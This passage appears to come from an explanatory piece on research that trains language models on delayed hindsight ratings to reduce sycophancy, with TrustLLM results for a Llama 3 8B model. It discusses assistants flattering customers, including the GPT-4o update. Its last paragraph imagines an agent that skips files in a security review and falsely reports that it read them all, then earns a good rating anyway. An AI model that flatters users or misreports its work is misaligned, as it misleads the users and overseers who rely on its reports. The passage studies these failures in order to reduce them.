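The two assistants' ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so a company that compared them only on immediate customer ratings would have missed that one left nearly two thirds of its customers with regrets. OpenAI's live comparison before the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

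Training on delayed ratings also brought modest improvements on tasks far from shopping, the only subject the researchers trained the models on. They tested the models on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. The average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. On a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively.

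In a shop, the simulation only has to look up whether a product has a feature. The method is harder to apply elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query may not capture consequences that unfold over many steps, as the consequences of an agent's work often do. Suppose an agent skips four of ten files in a security review and reports that it read them all. If the simulation shows the service running normally the next day, the simulated user will be satisfied and give the false report a good rating. Hindsight could lower the score only if the simulation included a flaw in one of the unread files and ran long enough for someone to exploit it.
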